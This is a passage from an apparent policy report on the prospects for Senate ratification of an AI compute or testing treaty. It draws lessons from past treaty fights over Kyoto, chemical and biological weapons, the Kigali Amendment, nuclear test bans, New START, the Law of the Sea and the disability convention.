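Most senators would probably have voted for Byrd's resolution, which asked developing countries to share the burden of cutting emissions, even if the industry coalition had never existed. Labour unions also opposed a treaty that exempted China and India, and Byrd came from a coal state. The 95 senators who voted for the resolution included Barbara Boxer, John Kerry and Paul Wellstone, who were not allies of the oil industry. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Byrd hoped the resolution would strengthen the position of American negotiators seeking a global treaty. All Our Yesterdays, a blog on climate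 history, presents the vote as the culmination of a well-funded corporate campaign, but the timing only partly fits. Industry lobbied senators beforehand, but its biggest advertising campaign, which reportedly cost $13 million, began in September, after the vote.

Lobbying better explains what happened next. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. From that year, Congress added clauses to spending bills that barred the Environmental Protection Agency from issuing rules to carry out the protocol before the Senate had approved it. Joe Knollenberg, who wrote the clauses, was a representative from the suburbs of Detroit, the centre of the car industry. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Soon afterwards, State Department officials prepared talking points for a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition that credited the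 group's input as one reason for his decision. Officials like to flatter the groups they meet, so this is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of the coalition's influence.

The Pentagon had little to do with the Kyoto Protocol's defeat. It had worried about limits on fuel for ships and aircraft, and negotiators agreed that countries would not have to count emissions from multilateral military operations approved under the UN Charter. This concession won the treaty few supporters in the Senate. A military exemption in an AI treaty might have as little effect if senators mainly objected that the treaty favoured China.

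The industry did not stay united. BP left the coalition around the time of the Kyoto talks, and Shell and Ford had left by the end of 1999. By then the Senate had been on record against the treaty for two years. If AI companies are slow to support a treaty, their support might also come too late.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors check civilian plants whose products could be used to make them. For American chemical companies, joining meant paperwork, inspections and some risk to trade secrets, but staying out would have meant losing sales. The treaty was due to take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined. If it stayed out, American exporters would need certificates from foreign buyers for certain chemicals from that day, and after three years members would stop trading some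 chemicals with American firms altogether. Senators quoted in the Congressional Record (1997) put the sales at risk at up to $600 million. This was about 1% of American chemical exports, but more than most companies expected to spend on inspections.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association advised negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention for years and helped shape its confidentiality rules. Before the vote, the heads of 53 large chemical companies wrote to the Senate, warning that without ratification they stood "to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales" (Congressional Record). Opponents such as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned that inspectors would demand to see companies' products, files and databases (*Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*). This argument was hard to make on behalf of companies that were asking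 for the treaty.

Military leaders supported the treaty too. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he spoke for the other chiefs and the commanders in the field (Congressional Record). The treaty required them to give up little, because Congress had already ordered the destruction of America's chemical weapons in 1985. Several former defence secretaries opposed it. Dick Cheney called it "worse than no treaty at all", and James Woolsey, a former CIA director, testified that the United States could not be confident of detecting small violations.

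Chemical makers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in both 1996 and 1997, so their support cannot explain why it failed in the first year and passed in the second. In April 1996 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 13 votes to 5, but in September its supporters called off the floor vote because they expected to lose. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, had come out against it. By April 1997 Dole had changed his mind, the treaty's trade penalties were days away, and the administration had accepted 28 conditions.

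Slade Gorton, a Republican from Washington state, explained his vote for the treaty in unusual detail and did not mention lost chemical sales. He had been inclined to vote no until that morning. He praised conditions that required warrants for inspections, kept American troops equipped against chemical attack and protected their use of tear gas. His last worry was that the treaty might force the United States to share defensive technology with countries such as Iran. President Clinton settled it by promising in a letter to withdraw if other countries used the treaty that way. The Independent reported that the same letter won over Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader.

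Every Democrat voted for the treaty and Republicans split 29 to 26 in favor, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*. Supporters needed 22 Republicans, so the treaty would have failed if eight of the 29 had voted no. Industry support may well have won eight votes, but Clinton's letter probably did too.

Opponents had other ways to stop the treaty. A week earlier, the Senate had passed a bill, by 53 votes to 44, that punished the use of chemical weapons in the United States (Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 45* (1997)). The bill let senators vote against chemical weapons without voting for the treaty, but it could not prevent foreign trade penalties.

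The resolution also reached the floor with five conditions that the administration could not accept. Two would have made the United States wait for Russia and for countries such as Iraq and North Korea to join. Another required American intelligence agencies to certify that they could verify compliance. An opponent of an AI treaty might propose something similar, such as a yearly certificate on hidden Chinese chip clusters. A majority of senators struck all five conditions. Senators will therefore sometimes reject a condition that sounds prudent if supporters can explain that nobody could meet it. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who had worked on the accepted conditions, then voted against the resolution because the other five had been removed.

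### How the Senate and Congress limited chemical inspections

The convention provides for routine inspections of plants that a government has declared, and for challenge inspections. In a challenge inspection, a member that accuses another of cheating can ask inspectors to visit any site on the accused country's territory. The request goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. This is much tougher than the AI draft by Scher and colleagues, in which China could block a visit by withholding its consent. The accused country must let the team inside the perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country, but may first cover equipment, remove papers and shut down computers unrelated to the accusation.

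The treaty forbids reservations, so the Senate wrote its demands as conditions that bound the president. One required the government to get a warrant whenever an owner refused to admit inspectors (U.S. Senate, 1997). For a routine inspection, a magistrate judge can issue an administrative warrant. A challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant, which must be based on probable cause and describe the place to be searched and what the inspectors may seize. The criminal-warrant standard is higher than the one the Supreme Court had set for workplace-safety inspections.

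Congress put these rules into an implementing law in 1998. Officials must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason" (U.S. Code). If the owner refuses, they can go to a judge. But anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law. A plant can also sign a facility agreement that sets out different procedures in advance (U.S. Code).

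To protect business secrets, the Senate threatened to withhold American money from the inspecting organisation. If an employee of the organisation deliberately leaks a company's confidential information and the company loses money, the president has 30 days to tell Congress. The organisation's head then has about nine months to waive the employee's legal immunity so that the company can sue. Otherwise the United States must withhold half of its yearly contribution until the organisation satisfies the president that it has resolved the matter with the company. The Senate also capped that contribution at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, though the president could pay more for some kinds of verification. It required the president to certify every year that the treaty was not significantly harming chemical, biotechnology and drug companies.

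The ban on sending samples abroad and the president's power to refuse an inspection on national security grounds (U.S. Code) weaken verification more. Amy Smithson, an arms control researcher, argued in Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* that this power directly contradicts what the United States promised when it joined. She was right about the text, but the power has mattered less in practice than it could have, because no member asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

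An AI treaty could inherit all these limits, since congressional staff would probably start from the 1998 law.

| Limit on chemical inspections | Equivalent for data centres | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal warrant for a challenge inspection | Evidence that a site is hiding a banned training run | A judge might not accept secret Chinese intelligence as probable cause |
| Samples stay in the United States | Chips and computer logs stay there too | Chinese experts would have to examine them in an American laboratory |
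| The president may refuse | The same power for both governments | Either side could protect the site that most needed checking |
| Penalties after a leak | The same penalties | Some deterrent, but a rival could not unlearn how a model was trained |
| Several days to prepare the site | Time to hide unrelated work | A developer could stop a training run and delete the records |

Chemicals leave traces on equipment that are hard to remove in a few days, but a stopped training run may leave none. The chemical treaty's timetable would therefore suit an AI treaty only if monitoring devices had been recording the chips' activity all along.

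Congress also took a long time to pass the limits. Senators had planned to vote on the implementing bill within weeks of approving the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both houses passed versions in 1997, but the bill died after the House added an unrelated provision. In May 1998 the Senate voted 90 to 4 for another version, this time as part of a bill imposing sanctions over Iran's missile programme (Voteview), and Clinton vetoed it over the sanctions. The law finally passed that October, eighteen months after the treaty vote, and inspectors did not reach a private American chemical plant until 2000. These delays happened even though hardly anyone in Congress opposed the implementing rules themselves. A compute limit would also face determined opponents, so it could take longer.

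Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, promised to carry out the Senate's 28 conditions but added that a condition cannot change how the Constitution divides power. In one condition, which applies beyond chemical weapons, the Senate declared that it would consider agreements limiting American forces or armaments in a militarily significant way only as treaties. A president who tried to approve a cap on military AI by simple majorities in both houses could expect opponents to cite this condition.

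### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add one, modelled on the chemical weapons treaty. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the protocol. The ambassador responsible, Donald Mahley, said that no change to the text could make it acceptable (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001)). Opponents needed no votes in the Senate because the decision never reached it.

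Drug and biotechnology companies would have had to declare some of their facilities and admit visitors. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the main drug lobby, told the government that it could accept investigations based on real evidence but not routine visits. Mahley argued along similar lines that a plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal how it produces a drug efficiently. A company that covered up its equipment might look guilty, and competitors could make false accusations to exploit this.

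These passages suggest that the industry had influence, but the government also had secrets to protect. Mahley described the American biodefence programme as the most extensive of any country in the talks. About six weeks later, the New York Times revealed several secret biodefence projects, including a plan to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Negotiators could have offered companies stronger protection if trade secrets had been the main problem, but Mahley ruled out any amendment. Some governments were also demanding an end to Western export controls in exchange for the protocol, so the talks might have failed even with American support. The drug companies' objections probably made the decision easier but did not determine it.

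Mahley's comparison of biology laboratories with chemical plants bears directly on AI. Few factories make the chemicals needed for nerve gas, and those that do need distinctive equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. A government can list them all, and an unlisted one looks suspicious. But almost any large biology laboratory could work on weapons. Mahley estimated that the United States had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant facilities, which opened, closed and moved often. Inspectors would have visited a random sample from a list that was itself almost random, mostly in countries that were not trying to build weapons.

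Large data centres resemble the chemical plants because they are few and conspicuous. Research on better training algorithms is more like biology, since a small team can do it almost anywhere and legitimate work looks much the same as banned work. A treaty that only counted chips could therefore borrow from the chemical convention, but most of Mahley's objections would apply to the research ban proposed by Scher and colleagues. They would also apply to smaller clusters if the threshold fell far enough.

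### The Kigali Amendment

When manufacturers gave up CFCs, many switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the planet. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to amend the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs. American companies such as Honeywell and Chemours, a former part of DuPont, had already developed replacements. Starting in 2033, parties to the amendment will not trade HFCs with non-parties, which gave American producers another reason to want ratification.

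By the time the Senate voted in September 2022, the Kigali Amendment required almost nothing new of American firms. Congress had already passed a law in December 2020 to phase down HFCs domestically, as Senator Shelley Moore Capito pointed out in the Congressional Record's *Treaty Document No. 117-1* (2022). The National Law Review's *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* (2022) predicted that the vote would have little direct legal effect. The armed forces also had little reason to object, because the 2020 law reserved supplies for critical military uses such as fire suppression in armoured vehicles.

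Supporters of the Kigali Amendment could present it as a way to sell American technology abroad. A 2018 industry report forecast 33,000 more manufacturing jobs and $5 billion more in exports by 2027, according to Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment*. The US Chamber of Commerce urged senators to vote yes and warned that it might count the vote in its annual scorecard.

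The Senate voted 69 to 27 in favour (Congressional Record, 2022). With 96 senators present, supporters needed 64 votes. All 48 Democrats and independents who voted were in favour, so they needed 16 Republicans and got 21 (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 343*). A Democratic majority of 51 would also need 16 Republicans to pass an AI treaty. Of the five cases, this is the one in which industry most plausibly made the difference, because few Republicans had another reason to vote for a climate treaty. Most Republicans who voted still opposed it, including Tom Cotton, Ted Cruz and John Thune. John Kennedy, who later proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, was one of its main Republican backers. His state, Louisiana, has factories that make refrigerants.

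The Senate also added a declaration that China is not a developing country, and told the secretary of state to propose removing China from the protocol's list of such countries. Mike Lee and Dan Sullivan offered this amendment, and senators of both parties voted for it, but Lee and Sullivan then voted against the treaty. Their amendment did no serious harm, and it may have reassured other Republicans. Supporters of an AI treaty might accept a similar statement about China to reassure Republicans, but its sponsors could still vote against the treaty.

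### What might move AI companies

| Case | What frontier AI shares with it | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | American firms face rules at home and want foreign rivals bound too | CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business |
| Kyoto Protocol | A limit on something many firms depend on, and fear of helping China | The main AI drafts would bind China |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A small number of large sites to inspect | Staying out would carry no trade penalty in most AI drafts |
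| Biological weapons protocol | Valuable trade secrets and secret government work | Large training runs are easier to find than laboratory work |
| Kigali Amendment | Leading firms may gain from standards that rivals find harder to meet | Congress has passed no frontier AI law |

The trade penalty the chemical industry faced would be hard to copy. It worked because about 70 countries had already ratified the convention and it was about to take effect without the United States. An AI treaty between Washington and Beijing could not start without American ratification, so companies would lose nothing by delaying it. A wider treaty could create a similar penalty if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined first and refused to sell chips or chip-making machines to countries outside it. Even Nvidia would then want the United States to join. But these governments depend on American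 military protection and would be very reluctant to cut off American customers.

Substitutes helped to win over DuPont and the refrigerant makers. Under a testing treaty, a developer could sell a tested model in place of an untested one, perhaps at a higher price. A compute limit would leave developers with much weaker substitutes. They could earn more from existing models or train more efficiently, but neither would replace the larger models their investors expect. In this respect, a frontier developer under a cap would be closer to a coal company facing Kyoto than to DuPont, for which CFCs were a small part of the business.

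The remaining option is to follow the Kigali Amendment, where Congress passed a refrigerant law first and the Senate approved the treaty 21 months later. If Congress required American developers to test their models, the companies would already be paying for the tests and would want Chinese developers to pay too. The voluntary White House Accord is a poor substitute for such a law, because dropping the Accord's commitments would cost a company less than lobbying for a treaty. Passing a law first would work badly for a compute limit, however, since few members of Congress would cap American training before China had agreed to do the same.

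The Law of the Sea convention has stalled despite support from oil, shipping and telecommunications companies. Chemical makers and refrigerant makers helped win Republican votes for two other treaties, but the senators they had to persuade either did not think the treaty would weaken the armed forces or give a rival a lasting advantage, or had been promised that it would not. Many Republicans would have those fears about a compute limit, and a letter from AI executives would do little to calm them.

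## What happened when defence and sovereignty objections led the fight?

Military support helps a treaty but has not guaranteed approval. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, backed the first four treaties in the table below, but the Senate approved only two. In all five fights, companies mattered less than fears about military weakness or foreign interference.

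| Treaty | Main purpose | Main objection | Main concession to doubters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground | The Soviet Union would cheat or keep a technical lead | Four safeguards, including more underground tests | Approved 80 to 19 in 1963 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Ban all nuclear tests | Small tests would escape detection, and untested warheads might fail | Six safeguards, including a programme to check warheads without tests | Rejected in 1999, with 48 for and 51 against |
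| New START | Limit the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | It would restrict missile defence while the arsenal aged | About $85 billion for nuclear modernisation | Approved 71 to 26 in 2010 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Set rules for navigation and seabed resources | An international body would control mining and collect royalties | A 1994 agreement that rewrote the mining rules | No vote, after 34 senators declared against it in 2012 |
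| Disability rights convention | Protect disabled people from discrimination | The UN would interfere with American parents | A declaration that American law already met the treaty's duties | Rejected in 2012, with 61 for and 38 against |

### How Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs

The Joint Chiefs of Staff spent years resisting a test ban. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could keep its superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments", as Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). A Joint Chiefs memorandum also warned that a draft treaty would leave a loophole for secret Soviet tests too small to detect.

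Underground tests were the loophole, because a small explosion there can look like an earthquake. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They first asked for 20 inspections a year, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered only two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

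The two sides avoided this dispute by leaving underground tests legal. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, most of which the United States had a good chance of detecting from outside. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted in their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) that such a treaty did not need on-site inspections.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff still had to decide whether to support the treaty. In August their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* set out four conditions. The treaty must not stop the United States from overcoming any important Soviet lead. Successful cheating must not seriously change the military balance. Withdrawal must be simple. If the treaty failed either of the first two conditions, it must bring enough other advantages to compensate.

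The Chiefs concluded that the treaty failed the first condition. The Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs and the United States would be unable to catch up, while the Soviets could probably match America's lead in small battlefield weapons by testing underground. But the Chiefs thought secret tests would bring only minor gains, and they expected the treaty to divide the Soviet Union from China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They decided these political advantages outweighed the technical losses.

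Their support depended on four safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests at short notice, and better equipment for detecting violations. They worried most that the treaty would make Western countries complacent, and the safeguards were partly meant to prevent that.

Scientists from the weapons laboratories disagreed in public. Edward Teller, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, attacked the treaty, and John Foster, then its director, thought the treaty a disadvantage on purely technical grounds. Norris Bradbury, who ran Los Alamos, was more reassuring. One dispute was over how high-altitude nuclear explosions blind the radar that missile defences depend on. The Congressional Record (1963) shows Senator Stuart Symington citing Bradbury and Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research chief, who both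 said the United States had learned enough from earlier tests to design around the problem. Symington also quoted Teller's admission that the Soviet lead in very large bombs was not very important.

Kennedy promised the safeguards in a letter to Senate leaders. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, had predicted that the letter would be "extremely helpful" in calming senators who feared the treaty would favour Russia, according to the Press' *Test-Ban Treaty* (1963). The treaty passed with 14 votes to spare.

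The safeguards also limited what the treaty achieved. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but Burr and Montford point out that it made underground tests routine, which helped both superpowers develop new weapons. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before.

An AI treaty could copy the 1963 design by covering only what other countries can see. It would cap training runs in large data centres and leave small clusters and research alone. The Chiefs' second condition would be harder to meet. In 1963 they could dismiss a few secret nuclear tests as a minor factor because both countries already had large arsenals. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, a state that hid 100,000 H100s might gain about seven months on its rival. A general who expected AI to decide future wars would find it hard to call that lead minor.

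### Why safeguards failed in 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which President Clinton signed in 1996, banned underground tests too, so Clinton could not offer continued underground testing, the safeguard that had mattered most to the Chiefs in 1963. He offered six others, and the most important was a programme to keep old warheads reliable without exploding any. Scientists would take warheads apart to look for signs of ageing and simulate explosions on supercomputers. If they could no longer vouch for a type of warhead that the country's deterrent depended on, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty.

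William Cohen, the defence secretary, and General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported the treaty with these safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. But six former defence secretaries opposed it. The directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators that they expected the programme to work but could not guarantee it, partly because some of its main tools would not be ready for years.

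That honest answer gave opponents one of their best arguments, which was that the treaty would last forever while the method for maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions was unproven. Verification raised a similar problem. A worldwide network of sensors would detect most explosions of any military importance, but the CIA had concluded that it could not monitor very small Russian tests precisely. Supporters replied that Russia would learn little from such tests. Senators had to weigh a known gap in detection against a technical judgement that few of them could assess themselves.

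The politics were also much worse than in 1963. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to act on the treaty for two years. Then Trent Lott, the majority leader and an opponent of the treaty, suddenly scheduled a vote, as AIP's *Vote Scheduled on Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) reported a week beforehand. Jon Kyl of Arizona had led a campaign to line up Republican votes against the treaty, while supporters had done little to prepare. When it became clear that the treaty would fail, 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay, but a few opponents refused the unanimous consent needed to cancel the vote.

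The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) lists 48 votes in favour and 51 against, with Robert Byrd, a Democrat, answering "present". Every other Democrat voted yes, but only four of the 54 Republicans did. The Senate's one independent, Bob Smith of New Hampshire, who had left the Republican Party that July, voted no. Kennedy needed 11 Republicans to join the 55 Democrats who voted for his treaty, and got 25. Clinton had only 45 Democrats in the Senate, so he would have needed 22 votes from outside his party even if Byrd had voted yes.

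It is hard to say how much the weaker safeguards mattered, partly because many Republicans had no wish to give Clinton a victory eight months after he survived an impeachment trial. But some of the 51 who voted no had supported earlier arms treaties, including Richard Lugar of Indiana, one of the Senate's leading experts on arms control. His vote is better evidence that the doubts about verification and old warheads were real.

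Many of the treaty's opponents still wanted the United States to refrain from nuclear testing. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999) found a consensus among Senate Republicans for continuing the voluntary halt that had begun in 1992. The halt avoided new tests while preserving the right to resume them. Senators could take the same position on AI by praising the voluntary White House Accord while voting against a treaty that would make its commitments permanent.

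### Which presidents win arms-control votes

Only Richard Nixon could have gone to China, the saying goes, because nobody could accuse him of being soft on communism. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) tests a version of this idea on arms-control treaties. It argues that a dovish president can also win ratification but usually has to concede more, typically by agreeing to new defence spending in areas the treaty does not cover. The paper calls this extra concession the ratification premium.

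They begin with a mathematical model in which each politician judges military spending by a formula:

benefit = (1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + f)

Here m is the share of America's resources that goes to the military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician cares about gaining an advantage over the rival, which is high for hawks and low for doves. Military spending leaves less for everything else but wins a larger share of whatever the two countries are competing for.

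Suppose the United States spends 20% and the rival 10%, and a treaty would halve both. The table shows each politician's benefit, calculated with the formula.

| Outcome | Hawk (g = 0.9) | Dove (g = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.40 | 1.07 |
| Treaty, and the rival complies | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Treaty, but the rival keeps spending 10% | 1.35 | 1.10 |

A hawkish president gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, so one who signs it must expect compliance. A dovish president gains whether or not the rival complies, so senators learn little from that president's signature, even if the treaty is safe.

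In the model, a dovish president can solve this problem by getting the endorsement of a hawkish senator who is an expert on defence and knows whether the treaty is safe. Less expert colleagues can then follow that senator. The president may have to offer something in return, such as a new bomber. The endorsement is still informative when everyone knows about the deal, because the hawk would demand much more to endorse an unsafe treaty.

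A president can also be too hawkish to sign any treaty. If the rival insists on deeper cuts than the president will accept, there is no treaty for the Senate to consider. President Trump's promise not to allow strong AI regulation seems to put him in this position on a compute limit.

Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms-control agreements, either between Washington and Moscow or with wider membership. The Senate approved all nine signed by Republican presidents and four of the six signed by Democrats. They do not consider the difference statistically significant. If the two failures had fallen at random among the 15 agreements, both would have been agreements signed by Democrats about one time in seven. Fifteen agreements are too few to establish whether the president's party affects approval, so most of the evidence comes from comparing two pairs of similar treaties.

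The first pair limited long-range nuclear missiles. Nixon's 1972 agreements passed easily. He promised new submarines and bombers to satisfy the Joint Chiefs, but he wanted those weapons anyway. President Carter signed the next agreement, SALT II, in June 1979. Senators doubted his judgement because he had already cancelled a bomber and spoken of eliminating all nuclear weapons. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom many colleagues trusted on defence, wanted military spending to grow by 4% to 5% a year instead of the 3% Carter had requested. Carter resisted for months before agreeing to about 4% on 12 December. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he gave up on ratification. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in August.

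Carter nearly won ratification of SALT II, which supports the idea that a dovish president can get a treaty ratified by making concessions to hawks. The evidence is limited, however, because the Senate never voted on the treaty and Nunn had not endorsed it before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that hawks have an advantage in making deals where leaders answer to voters, while doves have it in autocracies, because they want a deal more and do not have to convince the public. His two cases pair Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War, and Menachem Begin with Anwar Sadat in the peace between Israel and Egypt. Both negotiations succeeded, so they cannot show how often such pairings fail. If Goldfien is right, the best pair for an AI treaty would be an American president known for distrusting China and a Chinese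 leader who sincerely wants limits.

### What $85 billion bought for New START

The second pair comes from Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 cut each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 and added no new inspection system. John Kerry, then a senator, called it as flimsy a treaty as the Senate had ever considered, but no senator voted against it. Obama's New START, signed in April 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 and included inspections. It nearly failed in the Senate, although its terms were similar or better.

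Obama expected Republicans to ask for a more modern nuclear arsenal, so he promised $80 billion for it over ten years when he sent New START to the Senate. He negotiated mainly with Kyl, whom other Republicans treated as their representative. The administration met or exchanged messages with him at least thirty times. In the November elections Republicans gained six Senate seats, and a Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up". Obama added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion, but Kyl still opposed the treaty.

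The money still helped, because the offer remained open to everyone else. Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican who was also more hawkish than most senators, agreed to endorse the treaty. Former secretaries of state for the previous five Republican presidents published an article supporting it. Thirteen Republicans defied their leaders on 22 December, according to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*, and the treaty passed with six votes to spare.

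The Senate wrote many of Obama's promises into its resolution. The Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) includes a condition that he certify his intention to modernise or replace America's bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines. He also had to say he would seek full funding for two buildings for handling plutonium and uranium. If Congress provided less than the ten-year plan required, the president would have to explain within 60 days how to make up the shortfall and whether the United States should stay in the treaty.

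One of the buildings was for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and both Tennessee senators voted yes. They may have thought modernisation made the treaty safer, which is the assumption in the model, or they may have valued the jobs, and either motive would produce the same vote.

In February 2012, little more than a year after the vote, the administration backed away from the promise by proposing to delay the plutonium building by at least five years, but the United States stayed in the treaty. Senators who remember this may want the money before they vote on an AI treaty, rather than a plan to spend it later.

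Another condition required the president to certify every year that intelligence and inspections were good enough for "effective monitoring" of Russia and for timely warning if it prepared to break the limits. This standard is much easier to meet than proving that Russia had hidden nothing. If senators demanded a yearly certificate on Chinese data centres, supporters of an AI treaty could offer this wording instead of one that no president could honestly sign.

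The comparison between Bush and Obama is limited evidence for the premium. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, the parties had moved further apart, and many Republicans wanted to deny Obama a victory before the next election. Kreps and colleagues admit that partisanship and hawkishness have the same effect in their model, so a vote alone cannot separate them. Their measure of hawkishness is also crude because it is a general left-right score. It rates Nunn as slightly more dovish than the senator whose vote would have decided SALT II, although he is a hawk in the story.

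### The Navy against 34 senators

The Navy wanted the United States to join the Law of the Sea Convention because it protects the right of warships to pass through straits and other countries' coastal waters. In June 2012, six four-star officers, including the heads of the Navy and the Coast Guard, testified for it together. Two weeks later, the heads of the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the American Petroleum Institute and Verizon did the same. Oil companies wanted secure rights to drill more than 200 nautical miles from the coast, and Verizon wanted better protection for undersea cables.

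Opponents concentrated on the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica. When a member country's companies produce oil or gas more than 200 miles from its coast, the country must eventually pay up to 7% of the value of that production through the authority, which shares the money among other members. Critics called this a UN tax on American companies. Supporters answered that the oil companies were asking for the arrangement and that the United States would have a strong say in where the money went.

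Jim DeMint, a South Carolina Republican, collected signatures against the convention. On 16 July Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte announced their opposition, which brought the total to 34. Kerry, who by then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, never held a vote.

The military's advice may have had little influence because ignoring it seemed to do little harm. The United States already follows most of the convention's rules as customary law, and its warships were using the straits anyway, so a senator could vote no and expect the Navy to carry on as before. Supporters of an AI treaty would have a stronger argument, because no customary law requires China to limit its training runs and the United States could not get that limit by staying out of the treaty.

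An AI treaty might also give opponents less to object to. A council run by Washington and Beijing would collect no royalties and would not be part of the UN. But it might send Chinese inspectors into American data centres, which opponents would probably find at least as easy to attack as the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica.

### Homeschoolers and the disability convention

The disability rights convention had even broader support. Kerry told the Senate that 328 veterans' and disability organisations wanted it, and the Chamber of Commerce backed it too. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader disabled by a wartime injury, came to the chamber for the vote at 89. The convention drew on the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the proposed resolution of approval stated that American law already met the treaty's requirements.

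Homeschooling parents were the main organised opposition. The Congressional Record's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2012) reprints a letter from the Home School Legal Defense Association and other conservative groups, signed by forty organisations. The signatories feared that a passage about the "best interests of the child" would let officials overrule parents and force disabled children into government schools. As evidence, they cited a New Zealand law that lets an official send a child with special needs to a state school.

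Opponents of the disability treaty also cited the chemical weapons case against Carol Anne Bond as an example of another treaty being misused. A single heavy-handed prosecution under an AI law could be just as useful to opponents of later agreements.

Kerry could point out that the convention gave nobody a new right to sue in American courts and that its committee could only make suggestions. He asked Jim Inhofe of Oklahoma, whose daughter taught her children at home, whether he knew that no amendment could bind the United States without the Senate's approval. Inhofe said he did, but feared that officials would change the treaty's meaning through "clarification". He said he and Kerry had disagreed over the Law of the Sea for the same reason, sovereignty.

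Kyl made a better argument. He said the convention was "either fairly meaningless or it is really meaningful", and supporters could not claim both. If it changed nothing in American law, senators might reasonably ask why the country needed it. Kerry answered that it would push other countries towards American standards and help disabled veterans when they travelled.

On 4 December 2012 the convention received 61 votes, five short of the 66 it needed. Eight Republicans voted yes and 38 voted no, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 219*. Jerry Moran of Kansas, who had endorsed the convention in May, was among the 38. Opponents also objected to the timing of the vote, which had nothing to do with disability. In September, 36 Republicans had promised to oppose any treaty that came up between the election and the new Congress. Some senators may have objected mainly to the timing, so the homeschoolers'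 opposition may not fully explain the defeat.

The opposing groups were well organised, though. Concerned Women for America, which claimed more than 500,000 members, warned that it would count the vote on its scorecard. The day after the vote, Eagle Forum (2012) asked its supporters to call and thank the 38 senators. Lugar, who supported the convention, had lost a Republican primary in May, and other Republicans would have noticed.

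A small group can prevail in this way because its members care enough to write. In 1963 Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, told the Senate that polls showed overwhelming support for the test ban but her recent mail was mostly against it. She concluded that opponents felt more strongly than supporters. Smith voted no, although she said the mail had not significantly influenced her decision.

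A cap on the largest training runs would affect almost no households, so opponents might struggle to find an equivalent of the homeschoolers. A threshold that fell each year could create one if it eventually reached hobbyists and small companies. Inhofe's fear would also be more realistic, because several drafts let an international body tighten the threshold without another Senate vote. Supporters of those drafts could not promise, as Kerry could, that no later change would bind Americans without their senators' consent.

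### What differs when companies own the technology

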